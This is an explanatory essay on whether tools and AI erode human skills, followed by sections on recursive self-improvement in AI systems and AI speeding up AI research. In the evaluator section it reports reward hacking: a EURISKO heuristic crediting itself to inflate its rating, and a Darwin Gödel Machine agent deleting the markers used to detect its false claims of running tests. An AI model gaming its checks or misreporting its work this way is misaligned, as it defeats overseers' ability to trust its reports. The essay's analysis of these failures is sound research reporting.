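The hippocampus is one of the first parts of the brain that Alzheimer's disease damages. In a 2024 *BMJ* study, Vishal Patel and colleagues tested whether people who navigate for a living are less likely to die of the disease. They used American death certificates from 2020 to 2022, which gave the usual occupation of nearly nine million people. Alzheimer's was a cause of 3.9% of all these deaths, but of only 1.0% among taxi drivers and 0.7% among ambulance drivers. Adjusting for age at death and other factors narrowed the gap, but these two jobs still had the lowest shares of the 443 compared. Bus drivers and pilots, who mostly follow set routes, did not have similarly low shares.

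The study can't show that navigating protects the brain. Someone with early memory problems, or a lifelong poor memory for places, may avoid driving a taxi or give it up, which is reverse causation again. Taxi and ambulance drivers also died younger than average, often before the age at which Alzheimer's usually kills, and a statistical adjustment may not fully correct for this. The figures are shares of deaths, so a job with many deaths from other causes will have a smaller share from Alzheimer's even if its workers have the usual risk of the disease. The figure for ambulance drivers is based on only ten deaths from Alzheimer's. The researchers had no brain scans and no record of how much anyone navigated, and they present the result as a hypothesis for further study.

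### Inuit wayfinding

A skill can also disappear because young people never learn it. *Satellite Culture* (Aporta and Higgs, 2005) describes the arrival of GPS among Inuit hunters in Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic. Experienced hunters found their way by the wind, the shapes of snowdrifts, the stars, tides and currents, and had memorised hundreds of place-names. They learned this over years, mostly by travelling with older people. With GPS, a beginner could travel without most of this knowledge.

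This is an example of deskilling, which means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a tool does the work. The consequences can be serious, because a receiver can break or freeze, and the shortest route on its screen may not be safe. Some young travellers who got lost could not tell elders over the radio where they were, because they didn't know the local place names. McGill University's *Satellite Culture (Indigenous GIS)* explains that Aporta and Higgs drew on the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who worried that modern devices give people what they want while cutting them off from the surroundings and effort once involved in getting it.

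GPS was only one of the causes. Popular Science's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?* reports that many of the residents who knew most about traditional wayfinding were in their seventies or eighties and belonged to the last generation born on the land. Younger people had grown up in a permanent settlement and had less time to learn from their elders, so the skill may already have been declining when GPS arrived.

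Aporta and Higgs did not test anyone's intelligence, and nothing they describe suggests that young Inuit were less able to learn than their grandparents. A young hunter could presumably still learn to read the snow, given a good teacher and several winters. But elders kept most of this knowledge in their heads, so a community can lose it if they die before passing it on, even though its children are as able as ever.

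## Do calculators, search engines and AI assistants weaken other skills?

People worried that tools would weaken the mind long before GPS. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus the invention of writing and promises that it will make people wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that people will stop exercising their memories once they can rely on writing, and that pupils who read a lot without being taught will seem wise without being so.

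Thamus predicts that people will lose the ability to remember, and that readers will believe they have real understanding when they don't. He doesn't consider that people might sensibly give up a skill they no longer need. Hardly anyone now learns to work out square roots by hand, for example, and few people miss being able to do it.

People can lose a skill, never acquire it, or give it up, and each requires different evidence. To show that people have lost a skill, researchers need to test them without the tool before and after they start using it. To show that beginners fail to acquire a skill, researchers can compare those who learn with the tool to those who learn without it. To show that people have given up a skill, researchers can look at what they choose to do when they could still do the task themselves.

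### Why people offload, and what they forget

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines offloading as any physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task, such as tilting your head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Risko and Gilbert propose that people decide whether to offload partly by judging their own abilities, and these judgements can be wrong.

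In later experiments, Sam Gilbert and colleagues let people choose between remembering things unaided for full points and using reminders for fewer points. People chose reminders more often than was good for their scores, and many underestimated their memory. So people may offload tasks they could have done well unaided.

Offloading can also free the mind for something else. In 2015 Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone had people study a list of words in one computer file and then a second list in another. People remembered the second list better if they had saved the first file before moving on.

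People may not memorize what they expect to find again, which leaves them dependent on the record. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* describes experiments in which researchers secretly added items to people's external records. People rarely noticed, and often later remembered the added items as genuine.

### Calculators, search engines and autopilots

When pocket calculators reached schools in the 1970s, many parents and teachers feared that children would never learn arithmetic. In 2003 Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies of calculators in school mathematics. Pupils who had calculators in both lessons and tests did better at calculation and problem-solving, though this measures how well they worked with the tool. Results were mixed for pupils who learned with calculators but were tested without them, but Ellington found no sign that calculators had held back their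 skills.

An earlier review, by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart in 1986, found one exception in the fourth grade, where average pupils, aged nine or ten, seemed to learn basic skills less well if they used calculators for long periods. Children of that age are still learning the calculations that the calculator does for them. Older pupils are mostly learning to decide what to divide by what, which they still have to do when they use a calculator.

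In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published the best-known study of search engines. People typed forty trivia statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements recalled more of them than those who believed it would save them.

In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues tried to repeat 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. They failed to reproduce the result of one from Sparrow's paper, in which hard trivia questions seemed to make people think of computers. The failure weakens the paper's claim that people automatically think of the internet when they don't know something, but Camerer's team didn't test whether people forget what they have saved. Dana Schooler and Storm tested that in 2021 and found that people remembered saved information less well, but only when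 they had reason to trust that the saving worked.

Searching can also become a habit. PsyBlog's *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory* describes a 2016 experiment in which some people answered hard trivia questions with Google and others from memory. Everyone then got easier questions and could use Google. Of those who had used it earlier, 30% didn't try to answer a single easy question from memory. They had stopped using their memory for the moment, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they had lost it.

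Pilots are a better test of lost skill, because they learn to fly by hand and then let automation do most of the flying for years. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off some of the automation. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, working out which step came next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks. The researchers didn't test the pilots before they started using automation, so some of the weakness may have existed already.

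### Doctors who work with AI on some days

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system arrived to 22.4% in the three months after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95%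 confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average, so the study concerns a skill they already had.

The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients in the two periods differed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained. She also notes that the paper doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The AI researcher Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautions against blaming AI alone. Workload is another possible cause. The doctors did 795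 of the study's examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI, and tired doctors may miss more.

A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when doctors stop using AI altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

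| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was gone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but the trial found no lasting gain or loss. Their rate afterwards, 36.3%, was higher than at the start, but the doctors who had started with the lowest rates did few of the examinations in the last stage, which pushed the average up. The increase disappeared once the researchers took account of which doctor did each examination. The experienced doctors' rate didn't change reliably at any stage.

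Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline among the Polish doctors may be temporary. They were still using AI on other days, and may have got used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen. An earlier experiment, which both Zhou and Pedersen's group cite, found that people's eyes moved less across the picture when the AI was on. If that habit carries over to days without AI, the doctors may still know what an adenoma looks like but be watching less carefully.

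The Norwegian trial could easily have missed a small loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage, and that group had also gained well over a year of experience since the first stage, which could hide some deskilling. The experienced doctors got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

Learning with AI might help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI detection later did better on quality measures than those who trained without it. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences between individuals could explain the result.

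### A chatbot that gives answers and one that gives hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. After a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, some classes practised with only their books and notes. Some also had a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others had a version that gave hints but not answers. Everyone then took a test without any help.

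According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on the test. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. This version therefore prevented most of the harm but did not clearly improve pupils' unaided ability.

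The two chatbots differed in the information they were given as well as in their willingness to give answers. The ordinary one solved the problems correctly only about half the time, while the other's instructions included the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes. Some of the harm may therefore have come from wrong explanations. A more accurate chatbot might remove that harm, but it would also give pupils less reason to check its work.

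Thamus's second prediction fits these pupils fairly well. Those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving version overestimated how well they had done on the test.

The experiment measured failure to learn a skill over a few lessons, and evidence over longer periods is less direct. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, study time fell sharply on problems that AI can easily answer, and students later did worse on supervised questions about the same kind of material. Nobody assigned those students to use AI, so other changes in those years could have contributed.

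Teachers can offload work to AI too. FutureEd reports on an experiment in which pupils learned less when their teachers had AI. The harm was greatest among pupils whose teachers were already weaker. Alp Sungu, who ran the experiment with others and also worked on the Turkish study, thinks these teachers may have delegated work they should have done themselves. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

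### Programmers learning something new

People at work, like the Turkish pupils, often have to learn new methods. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant. Tamkin works at Anthropic, an AI company, and Shen did the research on its fellowship programme. Both tasks used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None of the participants had used it before. The AI could write a complete solution to either task on request. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

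The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 65%. The difference was 4.15 points out of 27, or 0.74 standard deviations. That is about 15% of the total points, although the paper and Anthropic's summary give 17%. The AI group finished only slightly faster on average, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Some people spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant.

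Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
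| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The two people with the highest average score let the AI write the code, as one of the lowest-scoring groups did, but unlike that group, they asked about the code afterwards. People who typed in the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

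The groups are tiny, though, and people chose how to use the AI. A programmer who asks how Trio works may be more curious or more able than one who doesn't, and might have scored higher with any method. The randomised comparison shows that access to AI reduced learning in this setting, but not that asking for explanations would have helped the other participants learn more.

The setting may also have exaggerated the harm. Participants had to work as fast as they could for a flat fee, and had no reason to remember Trio after that day. Someone who expects to use a library at work for the next five years might put more effort into learning it. But Shen and Tamkin think newer AI agents, which can complete whole tasks without a conversation, would reduce learning even more. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group remembered a month later.

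*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose records suggested that AI was replacing their practice improved more slowly. No such link appeared among users who had reached two elite competitions, perhaps because people who let AI do their practice rarely qualify for contests that ban it. The study infers AI use from patterns of activity, so it is weaker evidence of causation than Shen and Tamkin's experiment, but it covers years of practice instead of one hour.

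AI can also let people do work without learning to do it themselves. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data-science tasks with AI, but not once it was taken away. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants had lost no skill, since they couldn't do the tasks before. Using AI this way may suit a consultant who needs one chart, but it's a poor choice for someone who hopes to become a data scientist.

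### Essays and brain activity

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely reported study of AI and thinking, and one of the weakest. In three sessions, 54 people wrote essays, one group using ChatGPT, another a search engine and the third no tools. The researchers recorded brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through the scalp. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest links between signals from different parts of the brain, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them.

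Unsurprisingly, people are less able to quote sentences they didn't write. The more worrying claim comes from a fourth session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. Some links in their brain activity still seemed weaker, and the researchers suggested that these people had built up a "cognitive debt". Only 18 people took part in that session, including those who switched from no tools to ChatGPT.

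In their comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it needed about 159 participants. They also found that the paper didn't clearly explain how it had corrected for running up to a thousand statistical tests, and that it contradicted itself on the direction of one result from the fourth session. People in that session wrote about topics they had already covered, and no group kept its original tool for comparison, so familiarity could have affected the results. Different strategies or lower motivation may also explain the weaker links between brain signals. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those with no tools, which doesn't fit the idea that more outside help always means more cognitive debt.

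In *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, Georgiou (2025) randomly assigned students to write with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it reported less mental effort and attention. This supports the claim that people think less about an essay when AI helps write it, but it doesn't show that they become worse writers. To find that out, researchers would have to mark unaided essays from the same people before and after months of using AI.

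### The skill needed to check the machine

The evidence so far is strongest that AI can stop beginners from acquiring a skill, since both the Turkish study and Shen and Tamkin's were randomised experiments with a test at the end. Evidence that experts lose skills they already have comes mainly from the Polish clinics, and the Norwegian trial leaves that effect in doubt. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale, while records of how millions of people use AI show the work they produce but not what they could do alone. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale. None of these studies measured general intelligence.

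How much a missing skill matters depends on how often the tool fails and who has to notice. A shop assistant who has forgotten long division loses little, because calculators are almost never wrong. AI does make mistakes. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the Turkish study, gives this as a reason to worry about learning in fields where human experts must check AI output.

Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap between their two groups in debugging, which means finding and fixing errors in code. The programmers without AI encountered a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Many of the errors in the group without AI came from misunderstanding how Trio worked, so those programmers had to learn how it worked to continue. The programmers with AI didn't have to do this, and they were then worse at spotting faults in code, a skill people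 need to supervise an AI programmer.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to take over when something goes wrong, but that person kept in practice by doing the routine work. Casner's pilots could still fly the plane by hand, but they had trouble recognising a failed instrument. A programmer who learned the trade before AI may be able to rely on old knowledge for years. Someone who starts now will have to deliberately practise finding errors, even when the AI could finish the job sooner.

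## Can a program improve itself, and how far have such programs got?

A programmer who asks an AI assistant for code is using one program to write another. A program can also work on its own code, as compilers have done since the 1960s. Chiang uses compilers to explain why he expects self-improvement in software to stop early. Unlike his argument about numerals and wrenches, this one doesn't depend on whether tools ever made people more intelligent.

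### A compiler that compiles itself

People write a program as source code, in a language they can read, and a compiler turns it into instructions that a computer can run. Two compilers can turn the same source code into different instructions, which give the same results at different speeds. Chiang imagines a compiler called CompilerZero, which runs slowly and produces slow programs. A frustrated programmer writes the source code for a better one, CompilerOne. Three steps follow:

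1. CompilerZero translates the source code of CompilerOne. CompilerOne now produces fast programs, but it runs slowly itself, because its own instructions came from CompilerZero.
2. CompilerOne translates its own source code. The result, CompilerTwo, produces the same fast programs and also runs fast.
3. CompilerTwo translates that source code once more. The result is another copy of CompilerTwo.

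If CompilerOne takes ten minutes to translate a large program and CompilerTwo takes two minutes, every later version will also take two minutes. Programmers call this technique bootstrapping.

It stops because the source code contains all the rules for producing fast instructions, and no step changes the source code. CompilerOne and CompilerTwo follow the same rules at different speeds, so they turn the same input into the same output. The second step does improve the compiler, but only by applying to it rules that the programmer had already written. Compilers have become much better since the 1960s, and Chiang points out that human programmers made those improvements.

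He is right about compilers, but bootstrapping stops because no part of the process searches for better rules. A program that did search for them wouldn't have to stop for that reason, though we can't tell from the example how far it would get.

### What a continuing loop needs

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) divides self-improvement into stages in which a system finds its limitations, proposes changes, evaluates them and adopts the good ones. A compiler can't improve itself this way because it has no means of proposing changes, deciding which ones are improvements or keeping those that are.

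Suppose a programmer adds a second program that makes a random change to one of the compiler's rules, builds the changed compiler and uses it to translate a hundred test programs. If the translated programs run faster and still give the right answers, it keeps the change. This loop could produce a better compiler than CompilerTwo, but it would still be choosing changes at random on its thousandth attempt, and the easy improvements would run out. For the search to improve, the loop must also be able to alter how it chooses changes, for example by trying several methods and keeping whichever leads to the fastest compilers.

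A system that can alter its proposer may still not improve it. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) sets a stricter test. A system achieves a "recursive gain" if the successor it helps build needs less work to make the next improvement of similar size, or makes a bigger improvement with the same resources and information. The process counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI) only if such gains continue from each system to the next.

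A sequence of systems would pass the test if the first needed 100 hours of computing to make a compiler 1% faster, the second needed 80 hours for the next 1%, and the third needed 70. It would fail if the third needed 120 hours, even though the compiler would still be getting faster. Sunehag adds that improvements can arrive sooner even as each one takes more work, because more people and machines are working on them. Faster progress alone therefore doesn't show RSI.

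### EURISKO and the Gödel machine

Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that attempts to build a program that improves itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century, and that the idea had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy". One of the most ambitious attempts was EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

EURISKO worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases of anything that seems interesting. It stored these rules in the same form as the things they applied to, so a heuristic could change another heuristic, or even itself. This let EURISKO alter the part of itself that proposed ideas. Each heuristic had a number for its worth, which rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery. Lenat chose the subjects EURISKO worked on and regularly discarded its bad results.

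EURISKO's best-known success was in a tournament for a game in which players design fleets of spaceships within a budget. It tested designs in simulated battles, and its fleet won in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%. He never showed that later versions of EURISKO were better than earlier ones at finding new heuristics. In the mid-1980s he turned to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, because he had concluded that programs needed far more knowledge before they could learn much for themselves.

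In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design with a much stricter evaluator. As Zhang and colleagues explain, it may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only once it has formally proved that the change is beneficial. Its designers supply the initial goal and the axioms from which the proofs start. Because the machine relies on proofs instead of tests, it can't accept a bad change because of a lucky test result.

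Nobody has measured a practical gain from a full Gödel machine, because it is so hard to prove that a change to the program will be useful. For example, to prove that a change will help a chess program win more often, the machine would need a precise mathematical description of its future opponents. Zhang and colleagues note that working systems rely on statistical evidence instead of proof.

### Programs that rewrite code and retrain themselves

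Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that gives each version a score. Language models propose edits, the system runs the edited programs, and the highest-scoring ones become starting points for further edits. The language models, the problem and the test stay fixed during a run.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls AlphaEvolve the clearest example of AI output that feeds back into AI development. DeepMind reported that one of AlphaEvolve's discoveries made a calculation used in training Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Another recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources through better scheduling. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so its discoveries help train the models it depends on, but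 the effect is small. It would take 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time, and a model that is faster to train isn't necessarily better at proposing edits. DeepMind called this feedback moderate and said that it took months to reach the next version.

In the same month, researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces proofs with tests. It is a coding agent, meaning a language model and a surrounding program that lets it read, edit and run code. The agent rewrites the surrounding program, including the code it will use for the next rewrite, but doesn't change the language model. The system keeps working versions in an archive and can build a new version from any of them, so one that scores badly can still lead to a good one later.

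After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first version. In a comparison run where the agent doing the rewriting never changed, the best version solved 39%. Letting that agent change therefore seems to account for 11 of the 30 percentage points gained, although some of that difference may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues point out that the system still depends on outside benchmarks and on criteria that people designed.

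SEAL (self-adapting language models), a June 2025 method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, changes the language model itself. In one experiment, the model read a passage and wrote notes on it. A training program used the notes to adjust the model's internal numbers, and the model then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. When the notes led to better answers, the researchers trained the model on them so that it would write better notes.

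Before training on the passage, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, and adding the model's first notes raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of training the model to write better notes, its notes raised the score to 47.0%, slightly more than notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, did. SEAL therefore improved its own proposer, at least for this task, but the researchers supplied the questions, the correct answers and the training method. When the model was trained on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones fell.

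### A training campaign round by round

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete attempt to automate the training of a model. The researchers, who work at Amazon, had AI agents run the post-training of a language model for several weeks without human help. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from a huge amount of text, when developers train it further to make it better at particular tasks. This model had 30 billion adjustable numbers, and the aim was a high score in a public logic-puzzle contest run by the chipmaker NVIDIA.

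In each round, eight identical agents started from the same human-checked training code. One ran the standard recipe to show how much scores varied by chance. Each of the others explored a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training examples. They edited the code and data, launched training runs, fixed failures and scored the results. Another agent summarised the round, and a "meta agent" used the summary to rewrite the search policy for the next one. The starting code, the evaluation and a set of rules called the constitution stayed fixed.

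| Round | Main approach | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Starting point written by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Adjust basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combine earlier successes and check for chance effects | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Raise the internal score, especially on the weakest kind of puzzle | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Look for changes that carry over to the leaderboard | 0.89 | 0.86 |

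In the first two rounds, internal test scores were a good guide to leaderboard scores. In the third, the agents raised the internal score on equation puzzles, the weakest kind, from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall internal score rose by nine points, but the leaderboard score rose by only one. When an agent then gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. For the fourth round, the meta agent told the others to accept a lower internal score if a change improved the leaderboard score. The internal score fell by four points and the leaderboard score rose by one.

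Shi and colleagues regard this reversal as a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. It is impressive, but the agents were partly guided by the constitution, which already made the leaderboard the final authority and required the meta agent to treat the gap between the two scores as a warning sign. The agents themselves worked out which puzzles had caused the gap and what to try instead.

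The final score was one point below the best human entry and placed the system eighth of about 4,000. But the agents checked the leaderboard after every round and used it to choose their next steps, so the 0.86 did not come from a completely unseen test. Shi and colleagues ran only one such campaign, with one model and one contest. They also used the system to train models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but had no human entries of those sizes to compare them with.

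The leaderboard gains were two, two, one and one points, which shows no acceleration, although each point may be harder to gain near the top. The system also can't pass Sunehag's test as it stands, because the model it trains doesn't go on to train the next one. People made the most obvious improvement to the proposer. An earlier version gave the agents specialised roles, like a human research team, and when that failed, Shi and colleagues redesigned it. *EvoTrainer* (2026) automates a little more of this work by also revising the diagnostic tools it uses to interpret its training runs.

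### Why the evaluator is the weak point

Chen, Wang and Qu argue that every self-improvement loop rests on the claim that some signal can replace human judgement, and that the quality of this signal limits how much the system can improve. They rank proof checkers highest, because a sound checker never accepts an invalid proof. Tests that run a program come next, since they are reliable but a program can pass every test and still contain errors. Judgements by another AI model rank lower, because that model has its own biases, and a model's confidence in its own answers ranks last.

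They find that the most convincing examples of self-improvement use the signals near the top, though they describe this as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. To show what happens at the bottom, they cite an experiment in which models from three companies revised their own work ten times without any outside check. The amount of new content in each revision fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round was enough to make that amount rise again.

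A self-improving program can also raise its score without doing what its designers wanted. One of EURISKO's heuristics gained a very high worth rating by listing itself as a contributor to other heuristics' discoveries. A similar problem arose when the Darwin Gödel Machine was asked to stop its agent from claiming to have run tests that it hadn't. The scoring method used special markers in the agent's log to detect false claims. One version of the agent removed the markers and got a perfect score, although it still made false claims.

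Even with an honest test, chance alone can make a loop look successful. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, imagine a system that tries 99 changes that make no difference. Each score contains random error, and the system accepts a change whenever it beats the best score so far. On average, it will accept about four changes, and the score will rise by 2.5 times the typical random error. If that error is two points, the system will report a gain of five points without having improved. A new test not used to choose the changes would show no gain on average.

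Small tests can also miss rare failures. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), AI agents wrote and repaired programs for a simulated two-armed robot. To qualify, a program had to complete 100 trials without a safety failure, such as knocking an object out of the workspace. A program that fails in 1% of trials still has a 37% chance of passing (0.99^100). A longer test would catch more of these programs, but each trial takes time, so a loop that tests thousands of versions needs short tests.

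These problems are easiest to manage where a computer can check the answer, as in much of programming and mathematics, and harder in open-ended work such as choosing a research question. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals, on which twelve leading AI models overrated the proposals' soundness. They add that besides judging proposed questions, someone has to think of them and notice when old ones are no longer worth answering. Even with an accurate test, a program can keep improving at a task that no longer matters.

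The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman raises a related objection in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), asking what measure of error could have led a machine to discover calculus or the theory of evolution. Chiang asks much the same about a program that must handle every kind of problem. But people discovered calculus and evolution without such a measure, relying on argument, experiment and the judgement of other researchers, often over decades. An evaluator for research therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but nobody has yet shown that a machine can judge research well enough to direct its own improvement for long.

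### Whether the improver itself gets better

A better final program doesn't imply a better way of making programs. Suppose two programs both score zero on a test, but the first has a deep flaw and the second a simple mistake. Any improver would raise the first program's score by 10 points and the second's by 80. If an early improver works on the first program and a later improver on the second, the later one will look eight times as good, although both improvers are equally able.

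The opposite error is also possible, because even an excellent improver will gain very little when a program is already near the highest level its task allows. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, repairs raised success by 13 points on average, but programs that started well and programs that started badly ended up at similar levels, which depended mostly on the robot's task.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore recommend a swap test, in which researchers give an earlier and a later version of the improver the same starting program and the same budget, then test what each produces. This applies Sunehag's standard by showing whether the later version gets more from the same resources. The comparison for the Darwin Gödel Machine showed that letting the improver change was useful over a whole run, but it was a weaker test because the two runs soon had different programs to work on.

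Few studies carry out a swap test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 90 studies, up to October 2026, that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% tested the result on tasks that were not used to choose the changes, and 22% repeated the whole process and tested the results at least twice. Twenty-six claimed that their method of improvement had become better, but only four compared earlier and later versions of the method from the same starting point with the same budget.

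An AI system did much of the first reading for this count and made many mistakes. In a random sample that people read independently, the first two figures were lower, at 45% and 14%. People checked the comparisons between improvers separately, so the count of four is more reliable. The search covered only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, and companies may have better evidence that they haven't published. Still, most published claims of recursive gain lack the experiment that would test them.

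### A scale with five levels

Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that a September 2026 preprint by researchers in China proposes five levels of self-improvement for measuring progress towards "the last AI built by humans", a system that can create its own successors. People lead most of the development at the lower levels, and AI takes over more of it at the higher ones. The researchers hope that self-improvement could reduce the growing cost of building advanced models.

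*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes autonomy from strength of evidence. A system that runs for weeks without human help would rank high for autonomy even if its successors were no better at making further improvements, while one that needs a person to approve every change might still pass a swap test.

The computer scientist Peter Bentley objects that real self-improvement must also reach training, hardware and testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine falls well short of this standard because its language model never changes. SEAL and A-Evolve-Training reach training. AlphaEvolve also reaches hardware to a small extent. One of its discoveries simplified a circuit in Google's AI chips, but engineers still had to check the design and factories had to make the chips.

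Testing is the hardest of the three to hand over. If a system can rewrite its own test, its score may rise only because the test has become easier. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe one safeguard, in which each new version of the test must first agree with a fixed outside standard. That would make it safer for a system to revise its tests, but people would still have to choose the standard and notice if it stopped measuring what they wanted.

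## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Published systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine mostly work on one kind of task with a fixed test. Inside AI companies, researchers use each generation of models more freely, to write code, set up experiments and analyse results for the next. By late 2026 this was probably making the models improve faster, at least at Anthropic. It's hard to tell how much faster, because the companies hold most of the evidence and people often treat four different measures as if they were one.

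### Four measures that people confuse

The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its own software in May 2026. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, notes that several leading companies report that AI generates most of their new code. But this measure can overstate how much AI speeds up research. If someone who used to write fifty lines of code for an experiment now asks Claude for them, AI's share of that code goes from zero to 100%, but the person still chooses the experiment and may wait just as long for the result.

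Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code as they did in earlier years, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 of its researchers, the median estimate of their own uplift was about four times, which Anthropic thinks is probably also too high.

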